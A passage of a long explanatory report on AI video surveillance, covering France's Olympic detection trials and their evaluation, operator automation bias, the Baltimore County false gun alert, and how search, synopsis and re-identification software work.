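Settings such as cooldowns and limited hours of detection can reduce useless alerts, but each can also hide a real event. RATP kept its cooldown to 30 seconds because its stations were so busy that a longer one might have hidden something important. SNCF's operators wanted to pause a camera themselves when it kept raising useless alerts, but they could not change the settings without an interior ministry official present. This rule protected the public from operators who might redraw a detection zone for their own purposes, but it also meant that operators had to keep checking alerts they knew were pointless.

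### Cannes, before and after

During the 13-day film festival, 17 cameras produced 37,194 alerts, or one every 30 seconds, day and night. Each camera produced several hundred times as many alerts as a typical RATP camera. The officers handled 25,639 of the festival alerts and left more than 11,000 unchecked. With one officer on duty at a time, that meant handling an alert every 44 seconds, including the time to fill in a paper register. At that pace, the officers can only have glanced at many of the alerts. They called the system discouraging.

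Only the rules for closed areas and direction of travel worked. Weapon detection, which only Cannes tried, flagged outstretched arms and people scratching their noses, and missed some of the guns police officers were carrying.

Later in 2024 the town tried again at a music awards ceremony, a marathon and a Christmas market, with the same software company. Staff prepared earlier and chose cameras more carefully. They favoured cameras that were mounted lower and had a suitable resolution. The company raised the alert threshold and provided a contact for technical problems. An electronic log replaced the register, and a workstation with several screens let officers do other work between alerts. The officer who supervised the setup for the national police now knew the town and its staff.

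Some problems remained. During the marathon, the direction rule worked backwards, and the company did not fix it before the race ended. At the music awards, detection zones were badly placed because of poor coordination with the organisers. At the Christmas market, however, the software detected patrolling soldiers' weapons, which it had missed in May. It also flagged toy pistols and, once, a blunt katana that a visitor had won at a fairground stall. The katana alert was the only one at any of the Cannes events that officers went to the scene to check.

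By December the officers were satisfied and wanted to continue. Their opinion is good evidence that the system had become bearable to work with, but weaker evidence about detection. The committee gives no alert counts for the later events, and raising the threshold would have reduced alerts even if the software had started to miss more.

### Why nobody knows what the software missed

The committee asked the users several times to check video samples for missed events, but only some did, and only occasionally. The users blamed a lack of time and staff. The committee accepted this explanation for crowd movements, which are hard to count, but not for simpler events.

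SNCF compared its alerts with the incident reports that reached its command post and found that the software had missed none of the reported incidents it should have detected. This is mildly encouraging, but the reports include only incidents that somebody noticed, and the software is meant to catch some that people overlook. The comparison also showed that software can work correctly and still miss an event because its cameras don't have a suitable view. When there were crowd problems at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, none of the cameras set up to detect overcrowding had a view that could have shown it.

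At Vaires-sur-Marne, the Olympic rowing and canoeing venue, the software detected two police patrols entering a closed area. The committee asked whether it had missed any others, and the police established that there had been only two that day. This is very weak evidence that the software is reliable, because software that missed half of all patrols would still detect both patrols one time in four.

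Staging events would be a better method. If staff walked into closed areas 50 times, in different places and lighting, and the software detected 45 of the entries, its recall would probably lie between 78% and 97%. The committee wanted tests of this kind, including some with abandoned bags and simulated fires. RATP considered having its own staff stage a crowd movement in a closed station, but decided against it because it wasn't sure the law allowed a test outside a public event.

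### Why so few alerts led to action

The Comité d'évaluation looked for interventions in incidents that nobody would have detected without the software, and found very few. The Paris police had one, an intrusion at Vaires-sur-Marne. SNCF had seven in the whole trial, six for people in closed areas and one for an abandoned object. RATP's checkers passed 62 cases to the command post, and staff intervened in a few of them. RATP describes all 62 as operational interventions, including those where the only response was a second look at the screen.

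The 55 useful detections by the Paris police were about 13% of the 431 detections at the Paralympics, a far higher share than at RATP. Each led the command room to take some action, but the committee does not explain what the actions were, and it attributes only one intervention on the ground to the police software. The other actions may have been minor, or officers might have taken them anyway.

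The Olympics were a poor test of whether live alerts help, because police, soldiers, guards and volunteers filled the venues and stations and usually saw trouble before an operator could send anyone. At one stadium, the police pointed a camera with the software at a side entrance where officers were already checking everyone who came in. The software was most useful at Vaires-sur-Marne, where it monitored a large area across the river that had no permanent patrols. When it raised an alert, the police could check with a drone and send officers on bicycles. Even there, branches, animals and insects set off many false alerts.

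SNCF left out stations near the Stade de France because they had plenty of guards, and others because nobody could arrive in time to help. Live alerts are therefore most useful where there are too few staff to see everything but enough to respond, and the trial at the Olympics had few such places.

A few interventions can also be worth a lot. In one case, an alert led an SNCF operator to a person on the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord who, according to the company, had gone under a locomotive. Station guards responded, and the police arrested the person further on. SNCF says an accident could have killed someone and stopped trains between Paris and London for hours. Its share of the contract for 2024 was about €220,000, or some €31,500 for each of the seven interventions, excluding staff time. That is a lot to spend on moving someone off a closed platform, though not on preventing a death,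 and seven cases are too few to show how often the software does either.

Some benefits don't appear in counts of interventions. RATP discovered that passengers were crossing its tracks more often than staff had realised, and put security measures in place. It also used overcrowding alerts to adjust staffing after events. The committee reports that RATP halved its response time after an alert, but gives no times, so it is hard to know how much time this saved. An early alert about an abandoned object could help staff find the owner before they have to clear part of a station, which SNCF does about 14,000 times a year. This benefit was still mostly unrealised in 2024 because precision was so low.

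### What the users, the committee and the critics concluded

Most of the people who used the software wanted to keep it. Five of the six SNCF video operators who answered an internal survey favoured further trials, and one told the committee that the false alerts didn't bother him because he could always see what had caused them. RATP's staff were enthusiastic too. Paris police officers were more divided, and one said of the software, "It may be the future, not the present." SNCF's participants had all volunteered, which probably made their answers more favourable.

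The committee called the operational benefit "limited but real" because the alerts pointed operators to incidents they would otherwise have missed and helped them decide where to look. It said a trial of so few products, at such unusual events, could not settle whether cities should use AI on their cameras in general, and it left that decision to parliament.

La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights association, had met committee members in June 2024, before the Games. It called the Olympics a pretext for introducing a technology that threatened civil liberties and hardly worked. It feared that people would get used to the software and that face recognition would follow. It also argued that analysing the outline of someone's body might count as processing biometric data, even if the software never identifies the person. The committee disagreed on this last point but acknowledged that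 it was open to dispute.

The national human rights commission, the CNCDH, was more concerned with the operator. In an opinion of June 2024, it warned of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendations, and said that operators could end up carrying out the software's instructions instead of supervising it. It asked the authorities to find ways to protect operators' independence. In the trial, RATP's checkers rejected or set aside more than 99% of alerts, so they were not approving them out of habit. But an operator who rejects nearly every alert may also start to dismiss the rare one that matters, and nobody tested for that.

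The committee found no unlawful use of the software and no sign that users had chosen sites to target particular groups. It did find one failure that affected people's rights, the late publication of the permit for the start of the Olympics. The Paris police prefect signed the permit the day before the opening ceremony, but the authorities did not publish it until five days later, which made it harder to challenge in court.

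The users' requests give some support to the fear of gradual expansion. RATP wanted to detect fights and follow individuals without biometrics, and one of its staff hoped to find unlicensed street sellers. SNCF's operators suggested automatic real-time searches for people. None of these uses was legal in the trial. Wanting them is not sinister, but they are close to what the critics had predicted.

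### Trials in London, Mannheim and Hamburg

Other trials have covered behaviour that France excluded. The French Ministère de l'Intérieur's *Comparaison européenne et internationale sur les traitements algorithmiques en matière de vidéoprotection*, a set of short notes on foreign practice, describes a trial at Willesden Green, a London Underground station, from October 2022 to September 2023. Transport for London first meant to tackle fare evasion, but also used the software to look for crowd movements, crime and antisocial behaviour. The software had difficulty detecting assaults, and several times it issued an alert when a passenger had only raised an arm.

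Much of the London work consisted of training the software. Police officers showed weapons to the cameras when the station was closed so that the software could learn to recognise them. The French committee wanted staged exercises of this kind, but the London team used them to teach the software, not to measure how much it missed. Transport for London then announced that it was extending the system to other stations. The ministry's note gives no alert counts, so readers can't tell from it whether the results justified that decision.

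In Germany, Mannheim began a pilot in late 2018, and Hamburg started a three-month trial on Hansaplatz square in July 2023. According to a March 2024 note from the Ministère de l'Intérieur, the software does not recognise faces but registers patterns of behaviour that typically indicate crime. The note reports no accuracy figures or police responses for either city. Hamburg's later trial shows that the authorities were still interested in the approach, but it is not evidence that the approach works.

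Belgium's experience resembles that of the Cannes festival. Caroline Lequesne, a law lecturer and member of the French committee, cites a human rights group's report that police in Brussels received more alarms than they could act on, many of them false. She also notes press reports of productivity gains elsewhere in the country. Antwerp's police have nevertheless announced cameras that are supposed to recognise violent behaviour automatically.

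### From Olympic experiment to longer use

La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) reports that the French parliament has extended the experiment twice, first to 2027, citing the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps, and then to 2030 through article 50 of RIPOST, a wider security law. The Constitutional Council, which reviews whether laws respect the constitution, upheld nearly all of RIPOST in the summer of 2026.

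According to La Quadrature du Net, the new law changes where the software can run and for how long. Previously, police and transport operators could use it only for a particular event, such as a concert or football match. They can now also use it around buildings and public places that are especially exposed to terrorism or serious violence, whether that risk is permanent or due to exceptional circumstances. A ministerial order will list the buildings. Permits can last three months instead of one, and the authorities can renew them for as long as the threat continues. The association concludes that surveillance in some places could become almost permanent while still being legally classed as an experiment.

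The change also removes some of the obstacles that the users complained about in 2024. They would have time to adjust each camera as the weather and crowds changed, and they could run the software on ordinary days, when fewer officers are around and an alert is more likely to provide new information. The software may be better suited to the Winter Olympics than it was to Paris, since the organisers will have to control access to large, unfenced areas of mountain, much as the police did across the river at Vaires-sur-Marne.

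With longer use, evaluators could also measure recall more easily by staging events on the same cameras month after month. But in September 2026, La Quadrature du Net was still asking whether the evaluation committee would continue and which companies would supply the software.

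## How alerts change operators' judgement

After a few weeks with detection software, an operator has a rough idea of how often it is wrong and starts to adjust how they work with it. Ergonomists study two of these adjustments separately. Compliance means acting on an alert, for instance by dropping other work to open the camera. Reliance means relaxing when there is no alert, for instance by catching up on paperwork while the software monitors the quiet cameras.

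A city buys the software so that operators will rely on it, and problems start when they rely on it more or less than its performance justifies. After a long run of false alerts, operators may begin to ignore alerts altogether, which researchers often call the cry-wolf effect. The opposite error is automation bias, where an operator accepts a wrong alert without enough independent checking.

### False alerts and missed events

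False alerts mainly reduce compliance, meaning operators' readiness to act on an alert. Suppose the software monitoring a street sends forty alerts in one evening for friends hugging. The forty-first shows a man throwing a punch, and the operator takes two minutes to open it. The same operator may still relax when there are no alerts, since software that flags every hug seems unlikely to miss a fight.

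Missed events mainly reduce reliance, which is the operator's willingness to assume that nothing is happening when there is no alert. Suppose the software rarely sends false alerts but misses a punch, and the operator later hears about it from the police. On the next shift, the operator goes back to switching through the quiet cameras, but still opens every alert at once because the alerts have nearly always been right.

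Compliance (acting on an alarm) and reliance (trusting the aid when it is silent) overlap in practice. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) gave 32 students a tracking task and a monitoring task with an automated aid. An aid that tended to miss problems seemed to reduce only reliance. An aid that tended to give false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and hurt overall performance more than the aid that missed problems.

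Overreliance on alerts is hard to notice because nothing appears on the screen when the software misses a threat. A student injured in a January 2025 school shooting in Nashville is suing Omnilert, whose gun detection software was allegedly running but did not identify the gunman's pistol before he fired. The student argues that the company did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of the weapon limit detection (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). No court has ruled on these claims. Operators need to know these limits, including that cameras cannot show a pistol under a coat, to decide how closely to watch when there are no alerts.

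An operator's experience of past alerts should also affect how they read the next clip. Suppose a fight is three times as likely as a hug to produce a dim clip of two men grappling. If 80% of alerts are correct, the odds of a fight are 4 to 1 before the operator looks and 12 to 1 afterwards, or a probability of 92%. If 0.4% of alerts are correct, as on the invented network of 1,000 cameras, the odds start at 1 to 249 and rise to 3 to 249, or about 1.2%. An operator who sends a patrol in the first case and closes the alert in the second is therefore reasoning soundly.

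An observer therefore can't easily tell whether an operator has stopped paying attention or has judged the alerts correctly. The second operator needs stronger evidence. For the chance of a fight to reach 50%, the evidence would have to be 249 times as likely to come from a fight as from a hug. A longer clip or a second camera might provide that, but a two-second glance at a dim picture won't.

### How unreliable an aid can be

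An unreliable aid can be worse than none, because checking it takes attention away from the task. Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, combined results from 20 studies and found that people did worse with an aid than without one when its reliability was below about 70%.

A city can't use 70% as a minimum precision for alerts. The detector on the invented network is right about more than 99.99% of the clips it scores and only 0.4% of the alerts it sends, so it could pass or fail depending on which figure the city chose. The crossover also depends on how well operators do without help. A simple model makes this clearer:

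events found = a + (1 − a) × u × (1 − c)

- u is the share of events that operators find when they watch full time without software.
- c is the share of their time that checking alerts takes up.
- a is the share of events that they find through alerts, which is the software's recall multiplied by the share of true alerts that operators recognise as true.

Alert software helps if operators find more events with it than without it. This happens when a is greater than uc / (1 − u + uc), where a is the share of events that alerts lead operators to find, u is the share they would find unaided, and c is the share of their time spent checking alerts. Suppose checking alerts takes 60% of an operator's time. In a laboratory with one or two screens, people might find 80% of events unaided, so alerts would have to lead them to at least 71% of events for the software to help. An operator with 200 cameras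 might find only 20% unaided, which lowers the threshold to 13%. Software that detects half of all events would then help even if the operator wrongly dismissed 70% of its true alerts, because the remaining alerts would lead the operator to 15% of events.

The model assumes that operators' own watching suffers only in proportion to the time they lose. It also leaves out the harm done when they accept a false alert and send the police to someone who has done nothing. That harm is usually small when a camera detects people on a railway track, but much larger for a weapon alert.

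### What experiments with surveillance tasks found

Dadashi, Stedmon and Pridmore (2009), in *Automatic Components of Integrated CCTV Surveillance Systems*, tested whether operators' workload depends on how accurate the software is, what it does, and whether it gives them reliable information about its confidence. Confidence information significantly reduced workload, but the researchers found no evidence that greater accuracy did. This may be because operators who can't tell which results are doubtful have to check them all, even when few are wrong.

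In *Semi-automated CCTV surveillance* (2013), the same researchers, Dadashi, Stedmon and Pridmore, studied people detecting and tracking targets with a simulated system. Participants also had a secondary task, and their performance on it indicated how much attention they had to spare. When the system gave reliable confidence information, workload fell significantly and spare capacity rose. Spare capacity could help an operator notice something on another camera, but it does not measure how many incidents they find. A simulation can also be designed to give reliable confidence information, whereas a city's supplier would have to achieve that reliability on real streets.

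Ameen, Stone and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Security Systems*, measured detection directly. They recruited 30 students and local residents and gave a randomly chosen group surveillance training. Four days later, all the participants watched a 20-minute video of a walking crowd. Participants had to point the cursor at any abnormal behaviour that could disturb the crowd and describe it aloud. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with help from detection software.

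| Average change with the software | Untrained group | Trained group |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | 1.8 seconds faster | 1.1 seconds faster |
| Correct reports | 14.5 more | 18.3 more |
| Mistakes | 8.6 more | No significant change |
| Trust in the system, out of 100 | 15.7 points higher | No significant change |
| Confidence in their decisions, out of 100 | 22 points higher | No significant change |
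| Mental workload | No significant change | 15.9 points lower |

The software helped the untrained group find more incidents, but about 37% of their additional reports were mistakes. They also became much more confident. This is consistent with automation bias, although the published results don't separate mistakes people copied from the software from those they made themselves.

Training made more difference than the software did. Even without the software, the trained group made 25.5 more correct reports and 12.5 fewer mistakes than the untrained group. A city with a fixed budget might therefore do better to train its operators first, at least if they are as inexperienced as these volunteers.

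The experiment has two weaknesses. Everyone did the unaided session first, apparently with the same video, so practice may explain some of the gains in speed and correct reports, though it is less likely to explain the rise in mistakes. Incidents were also far more common than on a real street. With the software, the trained group made 29 more correct reports than the untrained group, so there were at least 29 incidents in 20 minutes. People who see an incident every 40 seconds or so have little chance to get bored or start ignoring alerts, and the study can't show what would happen after a month of false alerts.

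### Showing confidence and marking the trigger

The benefit that Dadashi and colleagues found depends on reliable confidence information, and a detector's raw score is often unreliable. Suppose developers train a weapon detector on clips of which half show a weapon, and a score of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, is accurate for those clips. If only one clip in 10,000 on a city's cameras shows a weapon, and the clips are otherwise similar, a clip with the same score has odds of 9 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.09%. An operator who took the 90% literally would overestimate the probability of a weapon about a thousandfold.

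A control room could instead display its own record, such as "operators confirmed 3 of the last 100 alerts like this one". This would be more accurate, but it might lead operators to look less carefully. Operators could sensibly use such figures to decide which alerts to open first rather than which to ignore, since a possible weapon may deserve a check even if only 3% of similar alerts were confirmed.

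Users in the French trials disagreed about another design choice, whether to mark what had triggered an alert. According to the Comité d'évaluation, the software could mark the trigger while staff were setting it up, but not during live use. RATP would have liked the marking in live use as well. SNCF did not ask for it, because it preferred its staff to analyse the picture without being influenced by the software. The police in Cannes also thought that human control was effective only if officers kept searching actively. The committee thought that marking could make checks simpler and help explain false alerts.

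I think both companies have a point, and the better choice depends on the event.

An abandoned bag is hard to find in a crowded station, so a box around it saves the operator time. If the box surrounds a bench instead, the operator can dismiss the alert at a glance. When the alert is for a suspected weapon, the operator can easily find the person's hand, but it is hard to decide what is in it. A box labelled "gun" suggests the answer before the operator has looked. It may also draw attention away from the rest of the picture, much as a scuffle in an alley kept soldiers from noticing a woman with a parcel.

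One compromise would be to play the clip unmarked for a few seconds and then let the operator turn the marking on. The available experiments don't show whether this would work. *Operator Machine Augmentation Resource Framework* (Ameen, Stone and colleagues, 2024) describes software that draws a box around each detection and labels the behaviour, so the team's later experiment compared marked video with no software at all. A fair test would give two groups the same alerts, some of them wrong, and mark what triggered them for only one group.

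### Requiring reasons and inserting tests

A control room could require operators to write down what they see before they escalate an alert, for example "dark object in right hand, shape unclear". This makes it harder to approve an alert without looking, and it shows the next person how strong the evidence is. Requiring a reason for every decision would add more than five and a half hours of work a day, assuming 1,000 alerts at 20 seconds each. Requiring reasons only for escalations would add a few minutes, but it would make rejecting an alert easier than accepting one, so a tired operator might reject a real fight to avoid the form. Neither Dadashi's team nor Ameen's tested a rule like this.

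A control room could check whether operators are making such errors by mixing recorded or staged incidents in with its alerts, much as airports add fake weapons to X-ray images. If staff staged events to test the software, as the French committee wanted, the control room could later reuse the recordings to test the operators who check the alerts.

The tests need to include both real incidents and harmless scenes. On the invented network, an operator who rejected every alert would be right 99.6% of the time but miss every assault, and only inserted incidents would reveal this quickly. Harmless scenes shown with a misleading label would test for automation bias. If an operator correctly rejects 20 of these in a row, the control room can be 95% confident that they would accept fewer than about 14% of similar scenes. An error rate close to that limit would still be high if each mistake sent armed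 police.

Tests also increase the share of alerts that look like real incidents. Adding 20 test incidents a day to the network's 1,004 alerts would raise the share that deserve a response from 0.4% to 2.3% and add about ten minutes of checking. But the control room has to stop every test before it reaches a dispatcher. An event in Baltimore County, Maryland, shows how easily an alert can go further than the people checking it intended.

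### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, four teenagers were waiting for a lift outside Kenwood High School after football practice. One was holding a bag of Doritos, and Omnilert's software flagged it as a possible gun. The school system's arrangement was similar to that of a city control centre, with software analysing pictures from thousands of existing cameras and people checking its alerts before calling the police.

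Omnilert's own staff made the first check and forwarded the alert. According to the students' lawsuit, the software had given a 90% probability that a gun was present. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times of the later steps:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sent the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police department representative reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
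| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

In the second check, three people looked at the alert and reached the right answer within about two minutes. But the principal and other staff also received alerts for their information, and the principal did not know that the alert had been cancelled.

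Maryland's inspector general for education found that the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet. Staff had sent the cancellation as a text message, and the inspector general concluded that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook it. The principal also tried to contact safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the school grounds.

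*School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that eight officers arrived in at least six cars, several with guns drawn. They ordered the boys to their knees, handcuffed and searched them. The officers had not seen the cancellation. WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports that several officers looked at the picture together afterwards and thought it looked more like a bag than a weapon.

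Automation bias can explain only part of this. Omnilert's reviewers may have trusted the software too much, but they may also have deliberately forwarded doubtful images and left the decision to the school. The principal watched the video before contacting the school's officer, and may have seen a gun partly because the alert suggested one. By the time the message reached the arriving officers, a doubtful and already cancelled software alert had become a report of a person with a weapon, which gave them no reason to suspect a software error.

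The inspector general also concluded that the software "did not show any bias", because it detects objects and doesn't use race or gender. The grandfather of the student with the bag, who is Black, was not convinced, and asked whether the principal would have called the authorities about white students. Software that doesn't use race can still make more mistakes about some groups, for example if poor contrast makes it harder to distinguish an object from a hand. People can also respond differently to the same alert depending on whom it shows.

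### Whether a person's decision makes an alert safe

A few days after the incident, the school superintendent, Myriam Rogers, defended the program as "based on human verification" and said that it had worked as intended. There is good evidence that the human checks were useful. According to Matthews, the inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring system filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the school system over two years, fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police. For every 10,000 objects flagged, therefore, about 400 alerts reached the schools and fewer than four required notifying the police. If the software had called the police directly, officers would have made at least 2,500 trips for each one needed.

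The lawsuit alleges that over 99% of the alerts were false positives, a stronger claim than the inspector general made. Some alerts were for replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look. But even if those alerts were reasonable, staff had to reject nearly all the alerts they checked, and the few they wrongly confirmed could put armed officers in front of children.

Human decisions also caused the police response at Kenwood. The principal reported the alert, the school's officer called the precinct, and the responding officers drew their guns. A rule that nobody may act on software alone would not have prevented this, because a person had watched the video before anyone called the police. The school system lacked a way to make sure that nobody acted on an alert after a reviewer had correctly rejected it.

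Sending an alert to many people raises the chance that someone will act on it after it has been cancelled. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department, and three of them cancelled it. If each of the other twelve had a 1% chance of missing the cancellation and calling for help, there would be about an 11% chance that at least one of them did. The extra recipients can be useful, because one of them might recognise a real gun that the reviewers had wrongly dismissed. It would be safer if they had to raise their concern with the reviewers, who would know why they had cancelled the alert.

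The students' lawyers propose something similar. *Omnilert Litigation*, by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, recommends that designated reviewers must agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. It also recommends that cancellations appear automatically in the police dispatch system and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, and having staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format.

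Officials told the inspector general that administrators had been trained in person before the system went live, but there were no attendance records to confirm it. The school system says it retrained all administrators and its police partners in November 2025. Retraining should help people remember the procedure, but a principal who believes a student has a gun will be in a hurry, so a large "cancelled" label across the video would be more reliable than memory.

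City surveillance involves the same handovers. An operator tells a dispatcher, who tells a patrol, and each may shorten the message. If a camera alert for a fight outside a bar turns out to be two friends hugging, the operator's correction has to reach the patrol before the officers arrive. Sending the picture with the message would let officers judge it for themselves, which the officers at Kenwood did only when it was too late.

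The lawyers also want dispatchers to tell officers when a call began with an AI alert. Officers might then approach more cautiously and look for other evidence before handcuffing anyone. But officers who have answered many false alerts might take the next one less seriously, so police forces would need to watch for the cry-wolf effect among patrols as well as operators.

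## How software searches recorded video

A city chooses which events a live detector reports, but it can't know in advance what an investigator will need to find. Search software therefore generates descriptions of the recorded video first and compares them with an investigator's query later.

### Building an index

Suppose police are looking for a person with a red rucksack near the station between 18:00 and 19:00. Twelve cameras cover the area, and some belong to shops. Staff collect the recordings, and software decodes each manufacturer's file format into frames it can analyse. This step can fail, as it did for the Scottish officer whose crime office could not play the footage it received.

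Next, someone has to align the clocks. If a shop's recorder runs four minutes fast, the footage police want from 18:00 to 19:00 is labelled 18:04 to 19:04.

The software then detects people and links the detections into tracks, much as it does in live monitoring. For each track, it can store attributes, which are labels such as "rucksack" or "red". It can also store an embedding, which is a list of numbers, often several hundred, calculated from the picture by a neural network. The network is trained to produce similar lists for things that look alike.

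Nikouei, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *EIQIS*, designed an index that small computers near the cameras fill in as the video arrives. One row gives a time (14:46:33), a person's position in the picture, a direction of movement (west) and a speed. When an operator sends a query, the system checks whether that operator's machine has permission to search the index, then searches the rows and returns a camera and a time. It doesn't need to open any video until the operator chooses a clip. One example search is for more than ten people together on a campus late at night.

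An index with no column for bags or colours can't be used to find a red rucksack, so someone would have to run new software over all the footage. Embeddings partly avoid this problem because nobody has to choose the labels beforehand, but they can still lose small details such as a badge on the rucksack.

### From a sentence to a ranked list

The software uses "near the station" and "18:00 to 19:00" to select the twelve cameras and the right hour, without analysing any images. This might leave 3,000 tracks of people. It then turns "person with a red rucksack" into an embedding too. This works because the network has learned from captioned pictures to give a caption and its picture similar numbers.

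A common way to compare the query with each track is cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · c) / (|q| × |c|)

- q is the query's embedding, and c is the embedding of a clip.
- q · c is what you get by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results.
- |q| and |c| are the lengths of the two lists, each the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

With three invented numbers instead of several hundred, let the query be (2, 2, 1), which has a length of 3.

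| Clip | c | q · c | Length of c | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with a red rucksack | (6, 7, 6) | 32 | 11 | 32/33 = 0.97 |
| Man in a red jacket with a black rucksack | (6, 2, 3) | 19 | 7 | 19/21 = 0.90 |
| Man in a blue coat with no bag | (−1, 2, 2) | 4 | 3 | 4/9 = 0.44 |

In a search for "red rucksack", the software might rank a woman carrying one first and a man with a red jacket and a rucksack of another colour a close second. This happens because networks of this kind often detect "red" and "rucksack" without detecting which object is red. The similarity score shows how well a clip matches the words compared with the other clips. A score of 0.97 does not mean a 97% chance that the clip is right, and the first clip in a list can be wrong even when its score is high.

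The investigator then opens the original recording, starting perhaps half a minute before the clip, to check the bag and see where the woman came from.

Filtering by attributes is stricter than ranking because it returns only tracks labelled both "rucksack" and "red". If the software labels the bag correctly in 90% of cases and the colour correctly in 80%, and the errors are independent, the filter finds 72% of the people it should. It leaves out the rest, whereas a ranked list would probably still show them further down. Filters are easier to explain, though, and an investigator can remove them one at a time to see what else appears.

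Search results also depend on which attributes investigators choose. Idrees and colleagues list height, weight, race, gender and appearance as possible search terms, along with objects such as an umbrella. Software has to estimate most of these from a small image, and witnesses also get them wrong. A bag's colour is a safer choice than a person's race, but it can look different under street lighting, and the person can take the bag off.

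### Showing different times together

Video synopsis helps an investigator who doesn't have a description to search for. Suppose three people cross an empty car park at 18:05, 18:20 and 18:50, each taking ten seconds. The software cuts each moving figure out of the video and plays all three at once over a picture of the empty car park. The investigator sees everyone who crossed during the hour in ten seconds, and can click on a figure to open the original recording at the time that person crossed.

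Researchers call each cut-out figure a tube, because it traces a shape through space and time. The difficulty is fitting many tubes on the screen without their covering one another. Hoshen and Peleg (2015), in *Live Video Synopsis for Multiple Cameras*, extended the idea to help with decisions in real time. When a guard's live camera shows people leaving a building, screens for the other cameras replay what those people did earlier. For each screen, the software looks for the set of tubes that makes this number as small as possible:

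E = α × C − Σₒ √(Σ_b P)

- C measures how much the tubes overlap on the screen, and α is how much weight the software gives to overlap.
- P is the probability that tube b shows person o, who is on the live camera now.
- The inner sum covers the chosen tubes, and the outer sum covers the people on the live camera.

The square root makes the software share the screen between people. Suppose the screen has room for two tubes. The first person has two likely tubes, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, and the second person has one with a probability of 0.4. Showing both of the first person's tubes scores √1.6, or about 1.26. Showing one tube for each person scores √0.9 + √0.4, or about 1.58, so the software does that. Without the square roots, it would have shown the first person twice and left out the second.

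In tests on video from a shop and a stadium, this method displayed 65% to 85% of the relevant tubes with little overlap, compared with only 15% to 30% when whole frames were replayed. However, the researchers matched people between cameras by hand, so the tests don't show how well the method would work when software makes matching errors.

A synopsis can also mislead viewers who forget that it shows events from different times together. Two people who crossed a car park 45 minutes apart may appear to be walking together, and a man may seem to run from someone who wasn't there at the time. Time labels on each figure help, but a jury should see the original footage.

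The same technique works poorly in a crowd, where tracks break and people block each other from view. Gallo and Thornton (2013), in *Fast dynamic video content exploration*, avoided tracking by rearranging the times at which individual pixels appear. They also timed people using the tool, which is unusual in this field.

### Matching a person across cameras

Once the investigator has found the woman with the red rucksack, re-identification software is used to find out where she went. It compares her picture with people on the other cameras by their overall appearance, mainly clothes, build and bags.

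Developers train it on pictures of the same people from several cameras. One common method uses three pictures at a time: the woman at the station, the same woman on a bridge, and a different woman with a similar bag. Training tries to reduce this loss:

loss = max(0, m + d(same) − d(different))

Here d is the distance between two embeddings, and m is the margin by which the wrong person should be further away than the right one. Suppose m is 0.3, the two pictures of the same woman are 0.6 apart, and the other woman is 0.5 away. The loss is 0.3 + 0.6 − 0.5, or 0.4, so training adjusts the network's settings. If the distances become 0.3 and 0.7, the loss falls to zero and these three pictures cause no further change.

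Testers score the ranked list. Rank-1 accuracy is how often the top result shows the right person. Average precision also rewards placing the other correct pictures near the top. If three pictures of the woman appear in first, third and sixth place, the precision at those points is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, and the average is 0.72. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the mean of this score over many searches.

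Hoshen and Peleg cited a method from 2013 that put the right person first about 30% of the time and in the top five more than 65% of the time. On Market-1501, a standard collection of images from six cameras outside a campus supermarket in Beijing, good systems now put the right person first more than 95% of the time. But they train on pictures from those same six cameras. Accuracy usually drops sharply on unfamiliar cameras, because the network has partly learned how the training cameras render colours and how high they are mounted. A city would need to test the software on volunteers walking past its own cameras.

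A recent test on weapons shows how much the quality of the starting picture can matter. In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) describe a system they built, which British police forces use to match photographs of knives to a catalogue of 543 types. Its mean average precision (mAP) was 86.5% on moderately difficult photographs and 65.3% on hard ones, many from real investigations, with odd angles or heavy obstruction. Adding about 125,000 irrelevant images lowered each score by less than two points. Because people can change their clothes, the test is weak evidence of how well software matches them. But it suggests that an investigator might gain more from finding a clearer first picture than from searching fewer cameras.

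### Asking questions of the footage

Vision-language models let investigators search video by asking a question such as "When did this person join the fight?" and attaching a photograph. *ForeSea* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers such questions. The system tracks people, stores an embedding for each track, retrieves the three clips closest to the question and passes them to a model that writes an answer and gives the time of the event. The team tested it on 1,041 multiple-choice questions about surveillance videos. They scored each time the system gave by dividing its overlap with the true event by the whole period the two cover together.

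| System | Correct answers | Average overlap with the true time |
|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA3, given the whole video | 64.6% | 13.2% |
| ForeSea | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| ForeSea, retrieving people and whole scenes | 66.9% | 18.4% |
| VideoLLaMA3, given human-written captions | 83.2% | 31.1% |

An overlap of 13.6% is poor. An answer that contains a 20-second event but covers almost two and a half minutes would get that score. The models often chose the right answer without finding the moment that proved it, which matters in an investigation. Even with the human-written captions the team had used to make the questions, the models got most of the times wrong.

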